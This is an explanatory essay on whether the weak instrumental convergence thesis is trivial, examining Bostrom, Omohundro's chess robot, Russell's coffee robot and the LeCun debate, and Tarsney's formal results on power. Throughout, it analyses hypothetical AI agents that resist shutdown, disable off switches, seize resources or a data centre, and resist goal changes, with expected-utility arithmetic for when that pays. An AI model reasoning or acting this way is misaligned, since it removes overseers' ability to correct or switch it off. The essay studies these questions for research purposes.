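# Is the Weak Instrumental Convergence Thesis Trivially True?

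## The weak thesis and what it would mean for it to be trivial

Philosophers and AI researchers distinguish between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few instrumental goals are useful for almost every final goal. Money, energy and computing power, for example, would help someone who wants to cover the Moon in advertising just as much as someone who wants to cure malaria. People who study the risks of AI care about this because it seems to let them predict some of what an AI will pursue even when nobody knows its final goals.

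It is fair to ask whether the weak thesis is informative. If "resources" just means things that help people get what they want, then of course resources help. Even Joseph Carlsmith, who has made one of the best-known cases for worrying about power-seeking AI, wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). But the same idea has supported substantive arguments in moral and political philosophy. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds it in Kant, on one common reading: people of limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their aims, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls rested part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which a rational person would want whatever their conception of a good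 life. Both arguments are controversial, but they suggest that we should work out what the charge of triviality means before accepting it.

### Bostrom's statement and the inference inside it

The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claimed that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, attaining certain instrumental values would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", implying that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

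The word "implying" joins a claim about what would help an agent to a prediction about what agents will do. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates the two and names each. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) does the same and adds a third claim, about how far the agents would go, because an argument for catastrophe needs it.

| Thesis | Claim | Gallow's name | Thorstad's name |
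|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Certain things, such as resources or survival, would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations | Convergent Instrumental Value Thesis | Goal Realization |
| Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things | Instrumental Convergence Thesis | Goal Pursuit |
| Strong | Agents are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity if they succeed | (none) | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |

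The two versions match closely but not perfectly. Gallow's second claim is that it would likely be *rational* for a superintelligent agent to pursue instrumental goals, while Thorstad's is that agents would likely pursue them. An agent that reasons badly could have good reason to gather resources and never think of doing so. Bostrom addresses this gap by focusing on very intelligent agents, which he expects to be better at recognising their own instrumental reasons.

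Writers use "instrumental convergence" for more than one of these claims. Thorstad lists three recent papers (by Adam Bales and colleagues, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales) that state it as the weak thesis alone. But in his abstract, Bostrom presents it as a claim about what agents will pursue. So a critic who calls instrumental convergence trivial and one who calls it unproven may both be right, each about a different claim.

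### Why "would help" does not give "will pursue"

Gallow uses himself as a counterexample to the inference. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Whether it makes sense to pursue something depends on what it would take, the odds of success, and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow thinks the common phrase "the AI will be incentivised to get resources" is ambiguous. It can mean that having the resources would be useful, which is easy to show, or that pursuing them would be rational, which is much harder to show.

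Some defenders reply that the drawbacks would be very small for a superintelligent agent. Bostrom's paper gives a version of this reply. Once someone can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could bring in the resources of a large part of the universe, so the launch would be worthwhile even for an agent that gained little from the extra material. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so claiming that the drawbacks are small is already a claim about the agent's desires. Bostrom is in a poor position to make such claims, since he also holds the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Each seems partly right, because the drawbacks of a launch depend both on how much fuel it takes, which is an engineering question, and on how much the agent minds using that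 fuel. Defending the pursuit thesis requires knowing both, and neither follows from the meaning of "resources".

Thorstad gives an example in which effort and risk play no part. Money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad (2026) generalizes the point in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several final goals, some weightier than others. The fact that survival helps with one of them does not show that it helps with the set as a whole, because another goal, such as respect for human preferences, may count against it. Anyone who predicts that AI systems will resist shutdown therefore has to make assumptions about which final goals those systems have and how much each one weighs.

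The strong thesis is a stronger claim still. Most people want their salary, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Bostrom comes close to the strong thesis at the end of his paper, where he writes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. He has given this agent a goal for which more resources always help and nothing else weighs against acquiring them.

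### Four complaints in one word

People who call the weak thesis trivial can mean at least four things, and answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

People who call the weak thesis trivial may mean that it is *analytic*, or true by the meanings of its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors". Anyone who understands this sentence can see that it is true, and no survey of ophthalmologists could refute it, whereas checking "Ophthalmologists are rich" requires evidence about their finances. Gallow shows how to make the weak thesis analytic by defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, which makes power useful by definition. He adds that birthday candles are useful in the same sense, provided they cost nothing, but that nobody should infer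 from this that superintelligent robots will carry them. A rough test for whether a claim is analytic is to replace its vague word with a concrete one. "Power helps with most goals" may be true by definition, but "Steel helps with most goals" is not.

Or they may mean that one can prove it *a priori*, without observing anything. For example, arithmetic shows that in a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly more than one half, given 365 equally likely birthdays. Most people find this surprising. Philosophers have long disputed whether mathematical truths of this kind are also analytic. From Gottlob Frege onwards, many hoped to show that they are, but the project ran into problems that have seemed intractable. Tarsney, who proves some versions of the thesis, concedes that his simplest results are elementary but denies that they are tautologies, except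 perhaps in a sense that would make all of mathematics tautological.

A third complaint is that the thesis is a fact about the world, but one that everybody knows. For example, wet roads could have turned out not to be more slippery than dry ones, but no one needs a study to check that they are. "Money helps with most goals" is probably a truth of this sort. It depends on there being people who will sell things, and money would be of little use on an uninhabited island. Obvious facts can still be important. Speed limits for rainy weather, for instance, have to take slippery roads into account.

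Finally, the thesis might be true but irrelevant to the question at hand. For example, a lottery win would help most tenants pay their rent, but knowing this doesn't help a landlord predict which tenants will pay in March. This complaint is the closest to Gallow's own position, since he finds the weak thesis plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list and objects mainly to what people infer from it.

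The first complaint does not imply the last, because a sentence that is true by definition can still matter to an argument. Suppose the law lets any doctor prescribe a certain drug. A patient who knows this can work out that an ophthalmologist may prescribe it, but needs the premise "Ophthalmologists are doctors" to get there. The law is the substantive premise, and the definitional one is needed to apply it to ophthalmologists. The weak thesis might work in the same way, linking a substantive claim about what AI systems want to a conclusion about what they will do. In that case, the thesis being true by definition would be no objection to the argument, and the argument's success would depend on the substantive claim.

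### Utility, expected utility and "most goals"

Deciding which complaint applies to a given version requires knowing what "help" and "most goals" mean in it. The formal versions take their definitions from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

Bostrom's phrase about increasing the chances of a goal fits an agent with a single goal that it either achieves or does not. Agents that care about several things, or care by degrees, need a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an act is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes o,

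EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × u(o),

where P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome given the act and u(o) is its utility. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, expected utility is simply the chance of success, so Bostrom's wording describes a special case. Tarsney and Gallow both assume that the agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, though one about how the agent reasons and not about what it wants.

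The weak thesis can hold for an agent when the pursuit thesis does not. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 if it carries on as it is, and would expect 0.9 if it controlled a large data centre. An attempt to take over the data centre succeeds one time in ten, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with 0.5. The attempt therefore has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. This is less than 0.6, so trying to take the data centre would be a mistake even though controlling it would help. With these utilities, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in four, and the definition of a resource does not determine that chance.

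"Most goals" is harder to define. There are infinitely many possible goals, so counting them can't show what most of them favour. For example, more steel would help an agent make at least n paperclips but not leave at least n tonnes of iron ore in the ground, and there is one goal of each kind for every whole number n. To say that most goals favour something, one needs a *distribution over goals*, which assigns probabilities to the goals an agent might have.

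The choice of distribution can decide the answer. For example, a stranger may pick one of two meal vouchers, one valid at any of three restaurants and the other valid only at a fourth. If each of the four is equally likely to be the stranger's favourite, there is a 75% chance that the first voucher covers it. But if the stranger is probably a vegetarian, and only the fourth restaurant serves vegetarian food, the second voucher becomes the better bet, even though neither voucher has changed.

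Writers on instrumental convergence weight possible goals differently. Tarsney tries to represent complete ignorance. He requires that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability of the utility function unchanged, that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Gallow starts from a similar idea but adds that learning how much an agent values one possible world should reveal nothing about how much it values another. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* refers instead to "most compactly describable goals", which favors goals that take few words to state.

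Alexander Turner, who proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, has warned against forgetting that these are choices. In his post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he imagines standing in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas, with one-way doors and only a few minutes to spend. The building's layout prevents him from having both fruits, but it doesn't determine which room he enters. He argues that facts about the environment similarly cannot establish that most agents will seek power without assumptions about which goals AI systems have and how they turn those goals into plans.

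The birthday problem assumes that births are spread evenly over the year. Real births are not, but the assumption is harmless because any unevenness makes a shared birthday more likely. Assuming that goals are drawn at random may not be harmless, because training a system for a particular task may make a desire for resources more or less common than it would be in a random draw. Gallow mentions this worry and sets it aside for the sake of argument, and Tarsney states that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are anything close to random.

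### What to ask of each version

The thesis comes in informal, mathematical and experimental versions, and the same three questions apply to all of them.

A result that looks like a discovery about agents may follow directly from the author's assumptions, either from a definition of power or from a distribution over goals that already favours that result.

The weak thesis is less trivial than its reputation suggests, at least when it concerns a specific thing, such as money or knowledge, because it could then have been false. Bostrom notes that software agents able to copy themselves need not care much about preserving any particular copy, and that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own. In Sharadin's example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. These cases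 do not refute the thesis, because "a wide range" leaves room for exceptions. But they show that someone has to check whether a given resource helps with a given goal, and to specify what amount "more" is being compared with.

Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict some of a superintelligent agent's behaviour with almost no knowledge of its final goals. He added that one can predict only that the agent would pursue the convergent values, not the specific actions it would take, which makes the prediction hard to test. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3 at different stages of its training, takes the thesis to be that capable, goal-directed systems would find such behaviour useful under some conditions. To get a forecast from a conditional thesis like this, one has to name the conditions and check whether actual systems meet them.

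## Two informal versions, the chess robot and the coffee robot

The two best-known informal arguments for instrumental convergence each describe a robot with one harmless task. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the earlier one in a March 2008 talk and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He argued that a robot built only to play chess would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to. The other argument, from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, is about a robot that fetches coffee. In 2019 it set off a public dispute among prominent people in the field.

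Chess was only an illustration. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to study their own workings and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and come to act like the rational agents of economic theory. They would also protect their goals from alteration and their measures of success from corruption. (A chess robot whose goal was to raise the win count in its memory could edit the count and never play.) They would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently.

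### What the chess argument assumes

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. His argument about the off switch has eight steps when spelled out in full.

| Step | Why accept it? |
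|---|---|
| 1. The robot does whatever gives it the most expected wins. | Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system, applied to this goal |
| 2. While it is off, it wins no games. | The meaning of "off", if only its own wins count |
| 3. If it stays on, it will win more games. | A claim about the world |
| 4. So staying on would help it win. | Follows from 2 and 3 |
| 5. It can foresee that someone may switch it off. | A claim about the world |
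| 6. It can do something to prevent this. | A claim about the world |
| 7. By its own utility function, doing so is worth the cost. | A claim about its circumstances and about what else it values |
| 8. So it will resist. | Follows from 1 and 4–7 |

Step 4 is the weak thesis for one agent and one instrumental goal. It assumes very little about the world, but it could still be false. If no good player will face the robot any more, staying on won't help it win. And if wins by its copies count as much as its own, losing one machine may hardly matter. Omohundro thinks that a robot with copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs. That is plausible, but it depends on what the robot knows and doesn't follow from the meaning of "goal".

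Getting from there to resistance takes further argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro condenses the argument to a conditional: if you want to play good chess, and you play none when turned off, you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to friends. The conditional leaves out what the robot could lose by trying, so it isn't the pure logic it sounds like. Suppose a chess club switches its robot off every evening and on again every morning. The robot could play ten extra games overnight by fighting the caretaker. If there is one chance in ten that the club then scraps it, with a thousand wins still ahead of it, the robot loses a hundred expected wins by resisting and gains at most ten, so it should let the caretaker switch it off.

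Omohundro states the other half of step 7 openly. He writes that his robot would even kill the roboticist, because nothing in its simple utility function counts against murder. He stipulates that the utility function is this simple, and a robot with a second goal might behave quite differently. He accepts this, since his remedy is to add "prosocial terms" to the utility functions of real systems.

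The argument about resources has the same structure. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks. But whether more computing power improves play depends on the game. A robot built never to lose at noughts and crosses gains nothing from a second processor, because a very small program can play that game perfectly. The chess robot's use for more resources also depends partly on the words "as many games as possible" in its goal, because there is always another game that extra resources could help it win.

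Real chess programs do none of this. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that they never could. A program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, which for a chess program is the game of chess. Fighting off a roboticist is not a move in the game, so the post calls such behaviour "impossible by definition", whereas the opposing side claims that it follows by simple logic.

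Omohundro and the Utrecht post describe different machines. Omohundro's robot chooses among actions in the world, and the post accepts that a chess player with that wider choice would find the tactics he describes. In a recent Human Progress essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. This is good evidence against the idea that anything we loosely call goal-seeking will protect itself. But it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument for robots that can foresee a shutdown and do something about it, which ordinary chess engines can't.

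Omohundro used the word "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that qualification makes it hard to say what would count against the claim. Bostrom shares the underlying idea but has reservations about the word, because "drive" suggests an urge that an agent feels and can sometimes resist through willpower. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, since it prevents trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file. The choice of word affects what we should predict, because hunger persists even when eating would be a bad idea, while someone who learns that they don't have to file a return has no urge to file one anyway. If self-preservation in a machine is like filing a tax return, it should disappear as soon as it stops serving the machine's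 final goal.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's example answers a view that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had held for years. In a 2015 Business Insider interview, *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, LeCun said there was no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, and that they would lack destructive emotions unless people built them in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, cites this interview for the view that an AI would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to. The paper counters with a line from Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

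LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador restated the view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 article for Scientific American. They argued that natural selection gave animals survival instincts. AI systems did not evolve, they wrote, so for them "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Russell joined the discussion below it. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

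Russell offered a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no numbers, but suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, so that expected utility equals the chance of success. If the human has a 1% chance of intervening, the robot's expected utility is 0.99 if it simply sets out. If it presses the button first, it is certain to deliver the coffee, so its expected utility is 1. More generally, if the chance of intervention is p, simply setting out has an expected utility of 1 − p, so pressing the button first is better whenever p is above zero.

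Russell is right that this is "a simple mathematical observation", since anyone can check it without evidence about real robots. But the result depends on his assumptions that the button always works, pressing it has no downside in itself, nobody retaliates, and the robot places no value on the human. The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 1% chance except where noted.

| Version of the problem | Set out at once | Press the button first | Better choice |
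|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's | 0.99 | 1 | Press |
| The human never switches the robot off | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| After a press, other people stop the robot 30% of the time | 0.99 | 0.7 | Set out |
| The utility function subtracts 10 for harming a human | 0.99 | −9 | Set out |

In all four versions the robot has to stay on to deliver the coffee, so the weak thesis is true of it. The differences between the versions affect only whether pressing the button is a sensible way to stay on.

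### What LeCun and Zador denied

Zador's objection belongs in the third row. He asked, "Who says that's an optimal solution?" Unless the robot is omnipotent, attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would change if one of the 2s were a 3. He had only said what was optimal in the problem as he defined it. Zador compared the problem instead to finding two numbers that add up to 4. Killing the human, in his comparison, is like answering 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice. Russell was right about his own problem, but Zador was asking how often real situations resemble it, and that can't be settled by the mathematics.

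The force field helps Russell's case more than Zador's. Suppose the robot in the last row, which loses 10 for harming anyone, can also lock the door on its way out at no cost. Locking the door harms no one and guarantees the coffee, so it has an expected utility of 1 and is better than setting out at once. The penalty saves the human's life but doesn't make the robot any easier to switch off, and Russell said that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided. Boudry suggests a rule that sets the reward to zero if the robot tries to resist shutdown. The rule works in this small problem, provided that it counts locking the door as resistance.

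LeCun gave five replies, but only the first is relevant to the weak thesis. Once the robot has brought the coffee, he wrote, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. That is true of the problem as Russell set it up, since there is no further reward to collect, and it limits how far the thesis applies to errands. Bostrom had considered a similar case, an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. It could keep using resources to check and recheck its work as long as it had nothing better to do. But the benefit of checking soon becomes tiny. A coffee robot that is 99.9% sure it has succeeded can raise its probability of success by at most 0.001 by staying on to check, so even a slight disadvantage to resisting shutdown would outweigh the benefit.

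LeCun's next two replies were about design. He wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms to the objective later. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. Russell answered that companies do choose bad objectives, and gave the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had maximised clicks and later stopped. Russell took this as proof that Facebook had started with the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as proof that people correct their mistakes.

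Adding safeguards from the start is the better of these two replies. Adding terms later is harder to defend because Omohundro's list includes resisting changes to one's goals. He argued that the chess robot would resist if someone tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. LeCun said that engineers will be able to modify a machine's objective directly, but this assumes the machine does not stop them, which is part of what Russell and Omohundro are worried about.

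LeCun's remaining replies were that even a super-intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine designed solely to neutralise it would win. Both replies concern the strong thesis. If they are right, a robot might still try to overpower people, but it would fail.

LeCun's complaint was that the thesis is true but irrelevant. He did not deny that survival would help a robot fetch coffee ("It's not that I don't understand it"), but he thought this mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build super-intelligent machines would give them moronic objectives.

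LeCun came closest to a deeper disagreement when he said that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Otherwise, he asked, why do non-social animals such as orangutans not try to dominate? In an agent that maximises expected utility, a subgoal's weight is its contribution to the final goal. For the coffee robot, protection from the off switch is worth 0.01 if the human intervenes 1% of the time and 0.9 if the human intervenes 90% of the time. Orangutans show that a fairly intelligent animal can get by without seeking dominance. But they live largely alone, as LeCun and Zador note in their article, so dominance might do little for them.

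LeCun also pointed out that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without using the objective. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that real machines met the conditions of the chess argument, but it is less so now that AI agents routinely plan and act over many steps.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, acted as a moderator. He thought the central disagreement was whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objectives and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. Both positions are compatible with the weak thesis.

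### Can people disagree about something empty?

Omohundro expected his audiences to say "Oh my goodness, yes" and start designing safer systems. Instead, some of them shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others called the argument anthropomorphic, or said that it applied only to evolved systems. These objections suggest a defence against the charge of triviality. People don't dispute trivial truths such as "ophthalmologists are doctors", so if very smart people have spent years disputing the thesis, it must be something that one could deny.

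The defence is weak because people do dispute tautologies. Plenty of adults will insist that a square is not a rectangle, usually because they picture a rectangle as having two long sides, but it is still one by definition. "Self-preservation" invites similar confusion. Someone who takes it to mean an instinct will deny that a coffee robot has one, while someone who takes it to mean "acting so as to stay on" will find that denial absurd.

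The inference has another problem here, because LeCun and Zador were mostly disputing other claims. Their disagreement with Russell is good evidence that the pursuit thesis and the strong thesis have content, but it is little evidence about the weak thesis. The history does count against the complaint that everybody already knew the weak thesis. LeCun and Zador's article argues that AI is unlikely to dominate us because it lacks a survival instinct, and never mentions that a machine might protect itself for the sake of some other goal. They had an answer to that possibility, but gave it only after Russell raised it.

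### What the coffee robot shows

The coffee robot is a counterexample to the view that self-preservation appears only where evolution or an engineer has installed it. Russell's robot desires only coffee, but it still acts to stay on. Self-protective behaviour can come from reasoning about means and ends as well as from natural selection, so an agent that didn't evolve can still protect itself. Bostrom had already made the general point that agents that place no final value on their own survival would, in a fairly wide range of conditions, still care about it as a means. The example's simplicity helps because one possible case is enough to refute the view, and a case that makes fewer assumptions is harder to explain away.

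The coffee robot is much weaker evidence about how real machines will behave. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a post responding to the debate, argues that the example conflates two kinds of robot. One is a specialised device, like a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder, for which "switch off the human" is just a label on a button. The other is a general servant that understands the English sentence "Fetch the coffee". This servant has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that freezing the coffee to prevent spills would be a mistake. On the post's account, it is unclear why a machine that gets all this right would be wrong about whether it may kill someone along the way. Perhaps general intelligence comes with some safeguards.

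That is probably the best case for LeCun's side, though knowing that people object to killing doesn't mean giving their objection any weight. Alexander Turner replied in the comments with an analogy. Suppose you had a proof that typing random characters into a certain computer would probably make it explode. It would be foolish to say "I won't type random characters" and carry on. You would want to know what sets off the explosion and whether the text you meant to type might do it too.

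Russell sometimes claimed more than his example supports. In a Vanity Fair interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. Omohundro was more careful and set aside "perverse" goals such as turning yourself off. *The Off-Switch Game* contains a less contrived exception. Suppose a robot wants whatever its owner wants, and thinks there is an 80% chance that she would enjoy the coffee (worth 10) and a 20% chance that it would make her ill (worth −20). Going ahead without waiting for her decision has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, if she can be relied on to switch the robot off exactly when the coffee would be bad for her. So the robot does better if it doesn't disable the switch, and if she reaches for it, staying on would no longer help the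 robot get what it wants.

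## Power as a larger set of options, the version proved from definitions

The chess robot and the coffee robot have one goal each, so neither example can show what holds for most goals. Writers who want a general result often use the more abstract idea of power in place of the off switch and the stolen computers. Joseph Carlsmith wrote that power is useful "almost by definition" and inferred that an AI system with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. Whether a definition of power can support that inference depends on the definition chosen.

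If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, as in Gallow's comparison with birthday candles, the "almost" is unnecessary. But Gallow adds that power in this sense is relative to an agent's ends. Someone who doesn't know a machine's ends doesn't know what would count as power for it, and has no reason to think that the machine can gain power only if humanity loses some. Thorstad makes a similar objection to the definition in Turner's theorems, which is roughly the average value an agent could achieve across the goals it might have. He writes that it would be no surprise if AI systems tried to be well placed to achieve their goals, but that a system whose goal was to save the whales would do the same.

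To help predict what an unknown agent will do, a definition of power has to leave that agent's particular goals out.

### Adding to a menu

One such definition is about options. An agent gains power if it can still do everything it could do before, and something else besides. It is then easy to prove that gaining power never lowers the best utility available to the agent. Call the smaller menu M and the larger one N, and let *a* be the best option on M. Since N contains everything on M, *a* is on N too, so the best option on N is at least as good as *a*. In symbols, if M ⊆ N, then

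max of u over N ≥ max of u over M.

The proof holds for every utility function, so it doesn't require a definition of "most goals". But it establishes only that having more options is never worse. An agent that would be no better off with more options has no reason to seek them.

How often more options are better, and by how much, depends on the distribution over goals. Suppose an agent can choose between two outcomes, then gains three more. If the five utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite is one of the three new ones with probability 3/5. The larger set of options is strictly better for 60% of goals and makes no difference to the other 40%. The highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the average best utility rises by 1/6, from 2/3 to 5/6.

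If an agent must give up more than 1/6 in utility to get the larger menu, it loses on average. Only about half of agents come out ahead when the sacrifice is 0.07, and only about 38% do when it is 1/6. The figures also depend on the new outcomes being independent. If they are the same dish on three different plates, an agent that doesn't care about plates will value them equally. The chance that the larger menu is better then falls to one in three, and the average gain to 1/12.

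The proof also assumes that adding options doesn't change the value of the existing ones. The blog post *Harmful Options* explains the intuition that if someone offers you an alternative you know is worse, you can keep doing what you were doing. It contrasts this with Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice*, a book about how more choices can make people less happy. Gallow gives two reasons why a rational agent might prefer fewer options. Deliberating over many options takes effort, so it can make sense to want a curated list, and having more options than other people can cause resentment. Avoiding temptation is a third reason, as when a dieter prefers restaurants without a dessert trolley.

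In each of these cases an old option has disappeared, so they don't refute the mathematics. The dieter, for example, can no longer have the fish without having to resist the cake. But the cases do show that in practice it is hard to add an option without removing another.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney extends the idea of a menu to risky plans with several steps. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through the tree ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach, and it may leave some choices to a coin toss. Following a strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a *lottery*. The agent's option set at a point in the tree contains every lottery it could get by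 following some strategy from there. An agent has more power when its option set is larger, and Tarsney's four notions of power differ in what counts as larger.

Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility, and its utility function can come from any distribution that meets his three conditions for ignorance. In short, the distribution must favour no outcome, rule out no range of utility functions, and almost never yield an indifferent agent. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random. The menu example used one such distribution, but Tarsney wants results that hold for all of them.

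He defines three grades of convergence, each for a choice between two positions. A ranking of positions is *weakly convergent* if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

All three of Tarsney's grades, including "weakly convergent", are about what an agent would choose. That makes them closer to the pursuit thesis than to the weak thesis, which is about what would help an agent. Weak convergence is also very easy to satisfy. Even a ranking that only ranks each position level with itself is weakly convergent, because an agent choosing between two identical positions is equally likely to pick either.

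### What Tarsney proves about larger option sets

His simplest notion of power is *inclusion*. One position confers more power than another if its option set contains all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Proposition 1 is that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

Half of the proof is the argument about menus. The best lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger set, so no agent does better with the smaller one. The other half shows that some agents do strictly better with the larger one. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, the smaller set has no dents or holes, so by a standard theorem of geometry a flat boundary can separate it from any lottery that only the larger set contains. This means that some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to it. Since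 no range of utility functions has probability zero, a random agent has some chance of having one of these. Agents with these utility functions choose the larger set and indifferent agents choose at random, so the larger set is chosen more than half the time. In the menu example, 60% of agents prefer the larger set and half of the other 40% pick it by chance, so it is chosen 80% of the time.

*Interiority* is a more demanding notion. The larger set has to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. For example, suppose a machine picks one of three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. In the weaker position, the agent has to accept these odds, while in the stronger one it can first move up to five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Unless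 the agent values all three outcomes equally, it gains by moving probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. A random agent almost certainly doesn't value them all equally, so power in the sense of interiority is absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

### The reply to the charge of triviality

Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark about tautological definitions when discussing these two results, but points out that Gallow was discussing a different notion, the ability to pursue whatever ends an agent has. Neither inclusion nor interiority is defined in terms of the agent's ends, so a short proof is needed to get from "has more options" to "is better placed to get what it wants". He gives two reasons for thinking the results are interesting even though the proofs are elementary.

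One reason is that they bear on what agents will pay or risk. Suppose an agent can settle for the weaker position, or try for the stronger one and end up with a bad outcome if it fails. If *p* is the chance of failure, trying is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × u(stronger) + p × u(bad outcome) > u(weaker).

When the stronger position is better by interiority, every agent with any preferences will try to reach it if *p* is small enough. When it is better only by inclusion, some agents gain nothing from it and won't accept any risk to reach it.

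In the machine example, this can give a fairly precise prediction. Suppose failure leads to whichever of the three outcomes the agent likes least, and that its best outcome has utility 1 and its worst has utility 0. If the agent values the remaining outcome at 1, its expected utility is 0.667 in the weaker position and 0.717 in the stronger one, so it should try for the stronger position if the chance of failure is below about 7%. If it values the remaining outcome at 0, its expected utilities are 0.333 and 0.383, and the limit is about 13%. For every other agent, the limit is between these two. So one can predict, without knowing which outcome the agent likes least, that it will accept a 5% risk of that outcome.

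This result doesn't follow from the claim that abilities with no drawbacks are useful. But it does follow from its assumptions by mathematics alone, so an experiment in which an agent refused the gamble would not refute it. The refusal would show that the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, or that it faced a different choice from the one described.

### Survival, information and resources

The other reason is that Propositions 1 and 2 seem to cover several of the more specific goals that people have called instrumentally convergent, though they cover some better than others.

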